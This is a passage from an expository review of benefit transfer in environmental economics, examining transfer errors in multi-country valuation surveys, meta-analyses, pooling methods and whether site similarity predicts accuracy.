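| UK | 26 | 35 | 34 | 15 |
| Average error | | 102% | 29% | 53% |

The function was close in Lithuania, where the true figure was very low, but it predicted a quarter of the measured value for Norway. The percentage formula penalizes underestimates like that one lightly. For example, predicting zero for every country would have given an average error of 100%, which is lower than the 116% from copying.

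Measuring the error by the logarithm of the ratio, which doesn't have this bias, reverses the result. On that measure, the copied values for the longer stretch were typically off by a factor of 1.8 and the function's predictions by a factor of 2.4. Copying was also more accurate for the shorter stretch, whichever order the questions came in. So the finding that functions are more accurate when the sites are dissimilar depends on how one measures the error.

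Averaged over both stretches and both question orders, the simple income adjustment has an error of about 42%, compared with 116% for copying and 61% for the function.

But with an elasticity of 0.5, the average error would be about 67%, mostly because of Lithuania. Nobody could have known the right elasticity without a survey in Lithuania.

### Why the function's predictions were so low

Bateman and colleagues expected functions to do badly between similar sites because of sampling noise in the coefficients. With several thousand respondents, though, there can't have been much noise. The income coefficient was 0.0008 euros of WTP per euro of income, with a standard error of 0.0002. Belgium's average income was about 17,000 euros above the average for the other four countries, so an error of one standard error in the coefficient would move the Belgian prediction by about 3 euros, but the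 prediction was 32 euros too low.

Another possible reason is that the researchers put each country's average income and distances into the equation instead of applying it to each household and averaging the results. The two methods give different answers when the equation is curved, and Bateman and colleagues suspected that working household by household would reduce the errors. But this equation curves only slightly. Given how much incomes vary within Belgium, using household incomes instead of the average would change the result by only about half a euro.

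The way the researchers dealt with zeros probably matters far more. About a quarter of the answers were zero, so they used a Tobit model, a regression for data that can't fall below some limit. It assumes that everyone has an underlying value, which may be negative, and that people whose underlying value is below zero answer zero. The equation predicts the average underlying value, m. To get the average that people would actually state, the analyst has to convert it:

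average WTP = m·Φ(m/σ) + σ·φ(m/σ)

Here σ is the spread of underlying values around the prediction, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is the normal density. In the working paper σ is about 79 euros. If m is 20 euros, the first term is 12 euros and the second is 31, for an average of 43.

The transferred values seem to include only the first term of the formula. Four of the five in the table are between 11 and 16 euros, whereas a full conversion would put them above 40. The results for Norway are a stronger clue. When the shorter stretch came second, the better-fitting function's prediction for it works out at about minus 3 euros, and the full formula can never give a negative number. According to the working paper, the coefficients need adjusting for censoring. The researchers may have rescaled them and left out the second term.

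This is an inference from rounded figures, and it applies only to the 2009 working paper. If it is right, adding the second term back, with σ at 79 throughout, would raise the predictions for the longer stretch to about 46 euros in Belgium, 42 in Denmark and Norway, 45 in the UK and 38 in Lithuania. The function would then be slightly more accurate than copying in the four similar countries and almost as inaccurate as copying in Lithuania, which is nearly the opposite of the published pattern.

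The regression gives another reason to doubt that the function had captured what was different about Lithuania. After allowing for distance and substitutes, values there were 65 euros below Denmark's, and including income reduced the gap only to 50. Most of the gap was therefore due to something else, possibly the survey method. Although the study used a common questionnaire, interviewers questioned people face to face in Lithuania and the UK, the two countries with the lowest values, while respondents in the other three answered online. The Lithuanians had also already answered valuation questions about other changes to their river.

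### Water shortages in four countries

The choice experiment on water conservation mentioned earlier is another test of this kind. For *Improving value transfer through socio-economic adjustments in a multicountry choice experiment*, Brouwer, Martin-Ortega and colleagues interviewed between 241 and 394 people in each of four drought-prone river basins in the summer of 2008, one each in Greece, Italy, Spain and Queensland, Australia. They used the answers to value five packages of improvements to water supply and river ecology.

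They estimated three models for each country. The first gives everyone the same weight on each attribute. The second, a mixed logit, lets the weights vary from person to person to allow for differences in taste that the survey data didn't explain. The third adds income, experience of water restrictions, and whether the respondent thought the environment should have priority for scarce water.

Among the three European countries, the average transfer error fell from 76% with the first model to 64% with the second, and the third model did not reduce it further. As with Lithuania, almost all of the gain came from one pairing. When Greek data predicted Spanish values, the average error fell from 150% to 77%, while across the other five pairings it stayed at about 61%.

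The extra variables may not have helped because their coefficients differed between countries. People who had lived through water restrictions were more likely to choose a conservation package in Italy, but less likely to in Spain and Australia. An analyst who applied the Italian coefficient to Spain would therefore adjust in the wrong direction. Brouwer and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of equal preferences in every test they ran.

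Income also caused problems. Dividing the income coefficients by the weights on cost shows that an extra 1,000 euros of household income was associated with about 21 euros more WTP in Greece and 3 euros more in Australia. Average income in the Australian sample was about 14,000 euros higher, partly because the Australian figure was before tax. The Greek slope therefore added about 290 euros to the Australian prediction, while Australia's own slope would have added about 40. This is an example of the problem described in the previous section, in which a wrong slope is multiplied by a large gap. The average error from Greece to Australia was 20% with the second model and 75% with the third.

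Pooling the other countries' data worked better. With the third model, it reduced the average error in Europe from 65% to 41%. Across all three models, the pooled prediction was closer than the one from a single country in 61% of cases. But the benefit depended on where a country stood in relation to the others:

| Policy site (third model) | Error from each single country | Error from the other two pooled |
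|---|---|---|
| Greece | 56% from Italy, 56% from Spain | 56% |
| Italy | 140% from Greece, 33% from Spain | 63% |
| Spain | 76% from Greece, 29% from Italy | 3% |

Spain's values lay between Greece's and Italy's, so the errors from those two countries offset each other when their data were pooled. Greece had the highest values, and pooling data from the two lower countries did not reduce its error. (The published errors for Greece are identical for both sources in all five scenarios, which may be a misprint.) For Italy, the pooled data did much better than Greek data and much worse than Spanish data. Pooling protects an analyst who doesn't know which source is better, but it gives a worse result than the better source would have given alone.

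### Different tastes or different attention

All these tests take the answers at face value, so when two sites differ, the researchers attribute the gap to the people or the places. In *Inferring attribute non-attendance from discrete choice experiments*, Glenk, Martin-Ortega and colleagues (2014) gave the same survey to the populations of two Spanish river basins and allowed for another possible cause, that some respondents had ignored some of the attributes when choosing.

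When respondents ignore an attribute, the estimated value can change a lot, especially if the attribute is cost. In the invented example from the first section, a better ecological state was worth 30 euros (0.6 divided by a weight on cost of 0.02). If a third of the respondents in one basin ignore cost, the average weight on cost falls to about 0.013 and the improvement appears to be worth 45 euros. Although people in both basins have the same tastes, transferring the value from one basin to the other would produce an error of 33% or 50%, depending on the direction.

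Glenk and colleagues compared a mixed logit with a model that groups respondents by which attributes they seem to have ignored. The second model gives the same weight on an attribute to everyone who attended to it. The mixed logit showed large differences in willingness to pay between the basins, and the second model significantly reduced the transfer errors.

However, the test assumes equal preferences from the start. The model infers from people's choices that they ignored an attribute, but someone who read about the fish and didn't care would make the same choices as someone who skipped that line. The difference matters for a transfer because indifference to fish is a real preference and belongs in the value, whereas a clearer questionnaire might get the person who skipped the line to consider it. Preference data for reward models have the same ambiguity. An annotator who skims two long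 medical answers and picks the longer one gives the same label as one who thinks the longer answer is better.

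## Typical errors when many studies are pooled

Each experiment in the previous section covers one good and a few places, so its average error is a poor guide to transfers in general. In *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013) collected 1,071 transfer errors from 31 convergent validity studies and found a median absolute error of 39%. Their slides of the same title give a mean of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%.

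The team found 40 studies from 1990 to 2009 and dropped nine. Three had missing data, two were not peer-reviewed and one was a duplicate. The other three used hedonic models, which infer values from property prices, or reported results that the team couldn't code. Student research assistants then coded every error using a common protocol, recording how the original study measured values and how the analyst transferred them.

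### Why the mean is four times the median

The difference comes from a small group of very large errors. Kaul and colleagues classed an error as an outlier if it lay outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). This rule removed 146 errors, or 14%. The remaining 925 had a median of 33%, a mean of 42% and a maximum of 172%.

These figures imply that the 146 outliers, one transfer in seven, had an average error of about 1,000% and account for nearly four-fifths of the 172% mean.

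At least when the values are positive, an underestimate's error can't exceed 100%, so the outliers must also all be overestimates, by a factor of more than 2.7. An underestimate by a factor of 2.7 has an error of only 63%, so it stays in the data. Removing outliers therefore discards the worst overestimates but keeps equally bad underestimates, which makes 42% too low as a typical error. The largest error came from a transferred value about 76 times the measured one.

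Half of the tested transfers had errors of more than 39%, and about one in seven gave a value at least 2.7 times too high.

### What goes with larger errors

Kaul and colleagues ran a meta-regression to find which choices are associated with larger errors. They also ran a nonparametric analysis, which doesn't assume that the effects add up. The table gives some of the effects from the slides, in percentage points of error. Effects for valuation methods are relative to transfers from a meta-analysis.

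| Characteristic of the transfer | Regression without outliers | Nonparametric average |
|---|---|---|
| Unit value rather than function | +11 | +115 |
| Change in quality rather than quantity | +25 | +233 |
| Data from several studies | −13 | −1 |
| Shared study area | −11 | +62 |
| Contingent valuation | −67 | 0 |
| Travel cost | −74 | +14 |
| Choice experiment | −26 | +221 |

The 2013 article by Kaul and colleagues mostly agrees with the slides' regression. Transferring functions produces lower errors than transferring unit values, changes in quantity transfer more accurately than changes in quality, and combining several studies tends to reduce errors. The article also finds that geographic similarity matters particularly for unit value transfers, and that contingent valuation has lower errors than other methods. In the regression, however, travel cost studies, which infer values from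 what people spend to visit a place, have slightly lower errors.

The regression assumes that each choice adds or removes a fixed number of percentage points, whatever else the analyst does. That can't be right, because it leads to negative predictions for an absolute error, which can't be below zero. The regression starts from an error of 75%. For a function transfer of contingent valuation results about a change in quantity, using several studies from the same area, it predicts 75 − 67 − 13 − 11 = −16% if its other variables are zero.

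The obvious alternative is to average the errors separately for every combination of characteristics, but there are 640 possible combinations and only 1,071 errors. In a chapter of *Benefit Transfer of Environmental and Resource Values*, a handbook edited by Johnston, Rolfe and colleagues (2015), Boyle, Kaul and Parmeter explain the compromise. To predict the error for one kind of transfer, the method averages all the observed errors but gives more weight to transfers of a similar kind:

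predicted error = Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

An observed transfer that matches on every characteristic has a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no characteristic on which it differs, the method multiplies the weight by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 excludes transfers that differ on that characteristic, while setting it to 1 means the characteristic has no effect. The analyst chooses the λ values that best predict each error from all the others.

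The two columns of the table differ so much partly because they use different data. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so data that stop at 172% can't produce effects of 221 or 233 points, and the nonparametric figures must include the outliers. The penalties for unit values and for changes in quality appear in both columns. In the second column, the benefit of combining several studies almost disappears and the benefit of a shared study area becomes a penalty of 62 points, so these two findings are much less secure.

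Even a well-supported average can describe few actual transfers. When Boyle, Kaul and Parmeter plotted the separate effects for one measure of quality change, about 85% were positive, but nearly half were close to zero and the largest were above 200 points. An analyst can't tell from the average which group a planned transfer belongs to.

### A few studies supply most of the errors

Rosenberger's chapter in the same handbook covers more studies, 38 in total, and lists 1,792 errors from unit value transfers and 756 from function transfers. The median error is 45% for unit values and 36% for functions, and the mean is 140% for unit values and 65% for functions. Rosenberger, too, takes these results as support for the popular view that functions perform better.

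However, the difference in means depends heavily on one study, a choice experiment on farmland by Colombo and Hanley. It supplies 288 of the unit value errors, including the one of 7,496%. These 288 errors average 446% and make up about half of the sum of all the unit value errors. Without them, the mean unit value error falls from 140% to about 81%.

The function total has the opposite problem. The table lists 744 errors from a meta-analysis by Stapler and Johnston, averaging 100% and 80% for two ways of choosing the inputs, but the counts add up to the total of 756 only without them. Including them would raise the mean error for functions from 65% to about 77%. With both changes, the gap between the mean errors for unit values and functions shrinks from 75 percentage points to about 4.

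Comparing the two methods within the same study is fairer, because the good, the sites and the survey are then usually the same. Johnston and colleagues' handbook includes 18 studies that tested both. Functions had a lower mean error in 11 and unit values in 5, while neither was clearly better in the other 2. Functions do seem to be better on average, but their typical advantage in these studies was only about 5 points, less than half of what Kaul and colleagues' regression suggests.

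Even this comparison isn't a randomized experiment, because researchers choose which sites to compare and which methods to try, and those choices may be related to how well a transfer works. Rosenberger points out that they also compare some pairs of sites merely because they can. A careful agency wouldn't make some of those transfers, so the published averages may overstate the errors to expect from good practice.

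Published errors could also be too small because researchers tend to study places that people already consider important. Rosenberger cites Hoehn's estimate that using the US wetland literature to value an ordinary wetland would exaggerate its value fourfold. Convergent validity tests would probably miss most of this exaggeration, because the policy site in a test is also a place that somebody chose to study.

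Significance tests are a weak guide to the size of transfer errors. In 55% of the 869 tests in the studies that Rosenberger reviewed, researchers rejected the hypothesis that the transferred and measured values were equal. But the correlation between a study's rejection rate and its median error was only 0.26. A study with many rejections could easily have smaller errors than one with few, probably because larger samples make small differences significant.

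### How much of the error comes from the surveys

Some of the 39% median error is noise in the surveys rather than a fault in the transfer, but sampling noise as large as in Ready and Navrud's example from the first section can't explain most of it. With that much noise, a perfect transfer would have a median error of about 19%. Because independent errors combine through their squares, removing the noise would only reduce the median from 39% to about 34%.

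Surveys can also be wrong in ways that a larger sample won't fix. Boyle and colleagues recall that economists in 1986 put the accuracy of contingent valuation at plus or minus 50%, though they think valuation studies have improved substantially since. In their slides, Kaul and colleagues compare transfer errors with the errors of stated preferences, using a 2005 review by Murphy and colleagues of how far stated values depart from actual payments. They give a median error of 35%, a mean of 160% and a maximum of 240%. These figures can't all be right, because if half of the errors are 35% or less and none exceeds 240%, the mean can't be above about 138%.

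The median errors are similar, 35% for stated preferences and 39% for transfers, but they measure different things, and an agency faces both at once. If survey answers are 35% above what people would really pay and the transferred value is 39% above the survey value, the agency's figure is 88% too high. If the transferred value is instead 39% below the survey value, the figure is 18% too low.

Transferring values is much easier when there are market prices, as property appraisal shows. An appraiser typically takes the sale prices of three similar properties nearby and adjusts them, which is effectively a value transfer. According to Boyle and colleagues, appraisals of US commercial property between 1980 and 1998 had an average error of 11%.

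### Predicting a value from many studies

*The Transfer of Benefit Measures* (Stellin and Candido, 2006) gives equations for the two ways to pool studies. An analyst who has the original answers from several surveys can estimate one function for all the households together. If only the published results are available, the analyst can run a meta-regression of average willingness to pay (WTP), with extra variables for how each study measured it.

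Pooling original survey answers has a fairly good record. In a 2001 test on water quality by VandenBerg and colleagues, pooling sites reduced the average error of functions from 44% to 18%, and the error of unit values from 42% to 31%. But pooled answers usually come from surveys that used the same questionnaire, and agencies rarely have several such surveys.

Lindhjem and Navrud (2008), in *How Reliable are Meta-Analyses for International Benefit Transfers?*, tested the more common situation. They collected 72 estimates of what people in Norway, Sweden and Finland would pay to protect forests or to have them managed with more care for wildlife and recreation. They converted the estimates to 2005 Norwegian kroner, adjusted for purchasing power. They coded 25 characteristics of each estimate, including the country, whether the forest was local or national, the season of the survey, and the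 response rate. They left out income, age and education, which had no significant effect. No simple measure of the forest's size significantly increased willingness to pay either.

In simplified form, their preferred equation was

ln WTP = a + b·X + c·P + d·M + error

where X describes the site, P the forest plan and M the survey method. To predict a value for a new forest, the analyst fills in X and P and assumes some M. The result is a logarithm, which the analyst converts back with

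WTP = exp(predicted ln WTP + s²/2)

where s² is the variance of the regression's errors. Without the second term, the formula would give something closer to a median than an average.

The choice of M can greatly change the predicted value. In their shortest equation, which kept 13 characteristics, assuming a mail survey with a high response rate instead of personal interviews divides the value by about 61. Moving the same survey from Norway to Sweden multiplies it by about 29. Neither factor is believable as a real effect. They largely offset each other, so replacing Norwegian interviews with such a mail survey in Sweden only about halves the value. The equation fits the existing surveys well, explaining 81% of the variation, but it can't reliably separate the effect of the country from that of the survey method, which is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting values where nobody has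 done a survey.

### Leaving a study out

A regression usually predicts the data used to estimate it better than it predicts new data. Lindhjem and Navrud therefore removed one estimate at a time, refitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing estimate. For the full logarithmic equation, the mean error rose from 52% to 222%. Excluding one extreme estimate from the data altogether brought the mean down to 62%. The median was 34%.

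This test is still too easy, because other estimates from the same survey remain in the data. In a harder test, Lindhjem and Navrud drew one estimate from each of 26 surveys and predicted it after removing all of that survey's estimates from the data. They compared two regressions, both excluding the extreme estimate, with several simpler methods.

| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
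| Average of all other surveys | 217% | 120% |
| Average of similar studies in all three countries | 166% | 85% |
| Average of similar domestic studies | 86% | 41% |
| Regression with 25 characteristics | 126% | 70% |
| Regression with 13 characteristics | 47% | 37% |
| Closest similar domestic estimate | 62% | 7% |

For the last row, Lindhjem and Navrud used whichever similar domestic estimate was closest to the right answer. An agency couldn't do this, but they wanted to find out how well a single study could do if the analyst always picked the best one. Even then the mean error was 62%, because for a few forests no similar domestic estimate was close.

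The shorter regression looks like the best practical method, but it used information an agency wouldn't have. Lindhjem and Navrud gave it the survey method of the study being predicted. They also seem to have selected its 13 characteristics using all the surveys, including the ones they later removed. This selection matters because keeping 25 characteristics instead of 13 more than doubled the mean error.

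The regression's advantage over a simple average also depends on a few forests. In the 20 of 26 surveys for which a domestic average is available, the shorter regression was closer in 11 and the domestic average in 9. Without the two forests where the domestic average did worst, the mean errors are about 33% for the regression and 39% for the average. Lindhjem and Navrud doubted that meta-regression was worth the extra effort, and their results support this.

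Lindhjem and Navrud saw no consistent pattern by country. For the seven Norwegian forests, the domestic average had a mean error of about 25%, against 42% for the shorter regression. For the eight Finnish forests, the regression's mean error was 16%, while the domestic average's was 123%, mostly because of one forest with an unusually low value. There are few forests in each group, but the results suggest that a simple average is likely to work when the local studies agree with each other, and that a regression is more useful when they don't.

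Meta-regression can also produce very large errors. A table from the Danish Environmental Protection Agency reports a 1998 test by Kirchhoff on recreation and wildlife habitat. Errors from meta-analysis ranged from 3 to 7,028%, so the worst prediction was about 71 times the measured value. Errors from single-study functions ranged from 2 to 475%.

Percentage errors are particularly large for low values. A regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the data, so it tends to overestimate the lowest values, and the percentage error divides that overestimate by a small number. In Lindhjem and Navrud's first test, the shorter regression had an average error of 109% for the lowest quarter of values and between 35 and 54% for the other three quarters.

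These results help explain an apparent contradiction in Kaul and colleagues' regression. Using several studies reduces the error by 13 points, yet transfers from a meta-analysis have larger errors than those from any other method in the table. Pooling gives the analyst more data, but in a meta-regression the analyst also has to reconcile studies with different questions and methods.

### How widely to pool

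Pooling many studies is sometimes more accurate than copying the single closest one. Suppose that the true values at the closest site and the policy site typically differ by 10 euros, and that the closest site's survey has a sampling error of 10 euros. If the two errors are independent, copying that study gives a typical error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 euros. Averaging many other studies removes nearly all the sampling error, but their sites' true average may differ from the policy site's value by some larger amount, D. Pooling is better if D is below 14 euros. This threshold is lower when the closest site is more similar to the policy site or its survey is larger.

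In Lindhjem and Navrud's data, adding similar studies from the two other countries raised the median error of a simple average from 41% to 85%. Although the three countries are alike in income, culture and the right to walk in private forests, the differences introduced by the extra studies evidently increased the error more than the larger sample reduced it.

An analyst has to decide how widely to search for studies. In the 2015 handbook, Boyle, Kaul and Parmeter describe how Moeltner and Rosenberger faced this choice when valuing fishing in cold-water rivers. Only four studies, with 29 estimates, matched exactly. Adding warm-water rivers, lakes and studies that mixed them brought the total to 30 studies and 230 estimates, but most of those estimates were not for cold-water rivers. A narrower search can produce more accurate estimates. Londoño and Johnston restricted their coral reef data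 to studies that tied willingness to pay directly to recreation. Their errors on reefs left out of the regression were lower than those of an earlier team that had searched more widely.

Bayesian methods combine sources of information, weighting each by its reliability, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one pool. If D in the example is also 14 euros, the closest study and the wider average should get equal weight, and the combined estimate has a typical error of about 10 euros, provided that the two errors are independent. In practice they won't be fully independent, because anything peculiar to the policy site affects both. The analyst also needs some idea of D, which is hard to estimate without data from the policy site.

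A Bayesian analyst can average over different equations too. With 11 optional characteristics there are 2,048 possible equations, and model averaging gives more weight to the ones the data support. This would suit the Norwegian, Swedish and Finnish data, where dropping 12 characteristics cut the mean error from 126% to 47%. Moeltner and colleagues have also used Bayesian models for studies that don't all report the same characteristics, so the analyst doesn't have to discard studies or variables.

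Locally weighted methods keep the wider pool but give more weight to studies that resemble the policy site. Kaul and colleagues' nonparametric analysis does this for transfer errors, and an analyst could use the same formula to predict willingness to pay. Its weights come from cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the estimation. But if the analyst leaves out one estimate at a time and keeps others from the same survey, the chosen weights may work better for surveys already in the pool than for new sites. Leaving out whole surveys would be closer to a real transfer.

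Machine learning methods that search for interactions face the same shortage of independent studies. A flexible model trained on a thousand errors from only 31 studies could learn the habits of individual research teams instead of anything useful for a new site. Language models would need an even stricter test. If one is asked to predict the value of a forest that has already been surveyed, the published answer may have been in its training data, and removing the study from the analyst's dataset won't change that. A fair test would use surveys whose results appeared after the model's training ended.

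## Does similarity between sites predict accuracy?

Giving more weight to studies of sites similar to the policy site helps only if similarity predicts accuracy. Most guidance assumes it does. A guide from the European marine research project MARBEFES (2026) still describes unit value transfer as a method for sites that are "similar enough". Boyle and colleagues list similarity as one of only two principles that economists generally accept for reducing transfer error, but find no agreement on what makes two sites similar.

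### What an analyst can compare beforehand

Two sites can be similar in several ways. They may be close together or share physical features, such as the width of a river or the fish in it. Their populations may be alike in income, age or education, and may have similar substitutes within reach. The changes planned at each site may also be alike in size and kind.

An analyst can compare sites in all these ways before running a survey, though not equally well. Distance comes from a map, income from a census, and forest cover from a land-use database. Counting substitutes takes more judgement, because someone has to decide whether a lake can replace a river. Engineers' plans give the size of the change, but two changes can be equal in acres and very different as percentages. Bateman and colleagues relied on existing data like this to judge which of their five countries were similar.

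Boyle and colleagues also count preferences as part of similarity. An analyst can't compare the two sites' preferences in advance, because the policy site has no preference data.

### Four towns in Rhode Island

*Choice experiments, site similarity and benefits transfer* (Johnston, 2007) tested whether several kinds of similarity between sites predicted actual transfer errors. In 2000, researchers mailed the same choice experiment to 1,000 residents in each of four Rhode Island towns, and 2,157 people replied. Each respondent chose three times between two plans for developing a 400-acre site in their own town. The plans differed in the acreage and density of new housing, the amount of open space, the quality of wildlife habitat, how visible the houses would be from the road, and the household's annual taxes.

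Exeter and West Greenwich are neighbouring rural towns that many people consider virtually identical. Coventry also borders West Greenwich but has about six times as many homes per square mile. Burrillville is 13 to 21 miles from the other three, and its housing density is between Coventry's and that of Exeter and West Greenwich. The table gives dollar values per household per year, calculated from Johnston's published differences and percentages.

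| | Burrillville | Coventry | Exeter | West Greenwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes per square mile | 105 | 219 | 38 | 36 |
| Average family income | $58,979 | $60,315 | $74,157 | $71,332 |
| Avoiding one more acre of housing | $2.11 | $0.96 | $1.93 | $1.71 |
| Avoiding one more house per acre | $164 | $111 | $144 | $120 |
| One more acre of open space beside developments | $0.63 | $0.71 | $0.99 | $1.06 |
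| One more acre of open space away from developments | $1.18 | $0.50 | $0.66 | $0.88 |

Housing density is a good guide to the value of avoiding another acre of housing. Transfers among the three less developed towns have errors of 8 to 23%, while transfers to or from the more developed Coventry have errors of 44 to 120%. Johnston attributes this to another acre of houses mattering less to people who already have many houses around them. Distance is a poor guide, since using Exeter's value for Burrillville, 21 miles away, gives an error of 8%, but using West Greenwich's value for neighbouring Coventry gives an error of 78%.

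Income is the better guide for open space beside developments. Transfers between towns with similar incomes have errors of 7 to 12%, compared with 28 to 67% for the other transfers. But matching on income to value housing acreage would pair Burrillville with Coventry, whose incomes are within $1,400 of each other but whose values for that acreage differ by more than a factor of two.

The income pattern may be due to chance. Johnston found no significant differences between the towns in the value of open space. An earlier draft, *Context Similarity and the Validity of Benefits Transfer* (Johnston 2006), used a different test and reported one at the 10% level. The evidence for differences in the value of avoiding housing is stronger. Of the 24 differences Johnston tested, six were significant at the 10% level. All six concerned the acreage or density of housing, and five involved Coventry.

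The values for Exeter and West Greenwich were about as close as a survey of this size could show. They differ by 17% on average, less than the about 23% that sampling noise alone would produce between towns with identical preferences. Johnston also ran equivalence tests with a tolerance of 40%. Only seven of the 24 comparisons passed, three of them between these two towns. For open space away from developments, the estimates were so noisy that every pair of towns would have failed even with identical values.

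Johnston also correlated the gaps in value with the gaps in each measure of similarity. The average absolute correlation was 0.81 for the density of farm and forest land, 0.68 for housing density, and 0.39 for distance. Johnston concluded that similar land use matters more than distance. That is probably right for housing, but the correlations are weak evidence because the six pairs come from only four towns. With four data points, even unrelated variables would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.5.

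The signs also conflict with standard theory, which predicts that open space is worth more where it is scarce. In these towns, people with more farm and forest land around them tended to pay more for an extra acre. Johnston suggests that people who care about open space had moved to the towns that have it, the kind of sorting Boyle and colleagues warn about. An analyst who adjusted the value for scarcity in the usual way would have moved it in the wrong direction.

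### Choosing a place to borrow from

Johnston calculated the error for each pair of towns in one direction only. In that direction, the average error always rises with the gap in housing density, from 17% for Exeter and West Greenwich to 53% for Coventry and West Greenwich. The pattern disappears when the transfers run the other way.

A more practical test is to treat each town in turn as the policy site and borrow from the other town most similar to it on a given measure. The next table gives the average error over the four features.

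| Policy site | Nearest on the map | Closest in housing density | Closest in income | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrillville | 39% (Coventry) | 30% (Exeter) | 39% (Coventry) | 30% (Exeter) |
| Coventry | 53% (West Greenwich) | 78% (Burrillville) | 78% (Burrillville) | 51% (Exeter) |
| Exeter | 17% (West Greenwich) | 17% (West Greenwich) | 17% (West Greenwich) | 17% (West Greenwich) |
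| West Greenwich | 16% (Exeter) or 32% (Coventry) | 16% (Exeter) | 16% (Exeter) | 16% (Exeter) |

Matching towns by either housing density or income pairs Coventry with Burrillville, its worst source. Across the four towns, the average error is 35% when the source is chosen by housing density, 38% by income, and 33% by distance, if the tie between West Greenwich's two neighbours is broken at random. Choosing every source at random would give an average error of about 37%. Exeter and West Greenwich were similar on every measure, but no measure was reliable for choosing a source for Coventry or Burrillville.

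An average over four features may be the wrong target. Housing density seems to matter for one feature and income for another, so a single ranking of sources can't be right for both.

The source of the values also mattered in England. Colombo and Hanley (2007), in *What Determines Prediction Errors In "Benefits Transfer" Models?*, surveyed people about landscape features in four upland farming regions, with the same features and levels in each. Even among these similar regions, transfer errors varied widely depending on which region supplied the values, whether the analyst used one region or pooled several, and whether the analyst transferred an average or a function. The published version, *How Can We Reduce the Errors from Benefits Transfer?* (Colombo and Hanley, 2008), adds that pooling more sites isn't always worthwhile economically, because each extra site means paying for another survey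 and the gain in accuracy may be small.

### Narrowing the pool

An analyst can also exclude studies that seem too different, instead of ranking individual sites. Berkman, Rogers and Waterfield (2018) checked how often the true value fell within the 95% confidence interval of the transferred estimate. In their full sample, this happened only 8% of the time. Restricting the sample to freshwater fishing raised the share to 16%, and for fishing in one region, Texas and the neighbouring states, it was 67% of 54 values. That is a large improvement, but they chose the region as an example, and others may have done worse. A higher share also doesn't necessarily mean smaller errors, because a value can fall within an interval simply because the interval is wide.

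Matthews, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2007), in *Testing the stability of the Benefit Transfer Function*, found that excluding unusual sites barely improved accuracy. They used a survey that asked visitors to 42 forests in Ireland, Northern Ireland and Scotland whether they would pay a given price for entry. One equation predicted willingness to pay (WTP) from factors such as the share of broadleaf trees, the length of the trails, crowding in the car park and visitors' income. They then looked for forests whose removal significantly changed the equation.

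Five forests failed this test. One was Belvoir, a free urban forest in Northern Ireland where many people walk in from nearby housing and come back often. Removing the five reduced the typical error at the remaining forests from 31 pence to 30, compared with an average value of £1.22, but made the prediction worse for many forests. Using the average value everywhere gave a typical error of 39 pence, so adjusting for the forests' features helped much more than removing the five. An agency couldn't run this test on a new forest, because it requires visitors' answers from every site.

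A programme's jurisdictional scale can affect transfer accuracy more than its location. Johnston and Duke ran choice experiments on preserving farmland in two states and at two jurisdictional scales. Transfers between states were more accurate than transfers between scales. Simple methods often did better than complex ones designed to correct for the difference in scale.

### Acres or percentages

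Whether two changes are the same size may depend on the unit. Suppose households would pay $30 for a plan to save 20 acres of a 200-acre marsh. That is $1.50 per acre, or $3 per percentage point of the marsh. The choice of unit makes no difference at the original marsh, because both give $30.

Now suppose the policy site is a 1,000-acre marsh, where another plan would also save 20 acres. The value per acre again gives $30. But 20 acres is 2% of this marsh, so the value per percentage point gives $6. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, the ratio of the marshes' sizes.

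Which unit is better depends on what people care about. Let T be the total area of the marsh, and suppose that

value of one acre ∝ T^(−k)

If k = 0, an acre is worth the same in any marsh, so acres are the right unit. If k = 1, only the share of the marsh matters, so percentages are the right unit. For values in between, neither is exact. If the policy marsh is r times as large as the study marsh, transferring by acres is off by a factor of r^k, and transferring by percentages is off by a factor of r^(1−k). Percentages therefore do better whenever k is above 0.5. With r = 5 and k = 0.7, the error is a factor of about 3.1 for acres and 1.6 for percentages.

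In *Relative Versus Absolute Commodity Measurements in Benefit Transfer*, Johnston and Zawojska worked out more general conditions and tested them with choice experiments on adapting to coastal floods in two Connecticut communities. Their results suggest that transfers may often be more accurate in relative units than in absolute ones. They also warn that the choice of unit may determine whether a transfer passes a convergent validity test. A transfer may therefore fail because of the unit rather than a difference in preferences.

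The Rhode Island values show why percentages can't be a general rule. If the towns' values for avoiding housing are measured relative to existing housing density, Burrillville and Coventry come within about 5% of each other, whereas in acres they differ by a factor of two. But Burrillville and Exeter, which are within 10% of each other in acres, then differ by a factor of three.

### Why close matches fail

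Changing the unit can't solve the problem when value isn't proportional to quantity in either unit. Mangroves, which protect coasts from storm waves, are an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 100 metres of mangroves halves the height of the waves. If developers clear a belt 100 metres wide, the waves behind it rise from 50% of their full height to 100%. If they clear an identical strip from a belt 500 metres wide, the waves rise only from about 3% to 6%. Clearing the same area therefore removes 16 times as much protection from the coast behind the narrow belt.

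An average value per hectare would be wrong for both coasts. The wide belt reduces wave height by 97%, an average of about 19 percentage points per 100 metres. If each belt lost a 100-metre strip, the wide belt's protection would fall by one-sixth of that average, and the narrow belt's by more than twice that average. MARBEFES therefore advises analysts to consider returns to scale when they scale a value to a site's area and population.

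The value of the mangroves also depends on who lives behind them, since the same trees on an empty coast would protect no homes. Six acres of wetland near Gramercy, Louisiana, were worth about $35,000 an acre because a neighbouring potato chip factory used them to treat its wastewater, so a similar wetland without a factory next door wouldn't have that value.

Location also affects how many households to count, so the total can be badly wrong even if the value per household transfers perfectly. In Britain, officials used transferred values when deciding whether to withhold water companies' licences to take water from rivers. The OECD recounts that one of these decisions, about the River Kennet, was reversed as a result of a judicial review. The officials' estimate of the number of households that valued the river without using it was 75 times too high.

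Differences in taste are harder to find because they don't appear on a map or in a census. Johnston cites a test by Hanley and colleagues that firmly rejected the hypothesis that people place equal value on improvements to rivers that had seemed very similar beforehand. In the European river survey, too, income explained only a small part of the gap between Lithuania and Denmark.

### Similar in what?

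The evidence supports a limited rule: similarity helps when the analyst measures it on the things that drive the value in question, while a general resemblance is weak evidence. For a value that depends on several characteristics, a suitable measure of the difference between two sites is

|b₁(x₁P − x₁S) + b₂(x₂P − x₂S) + …|

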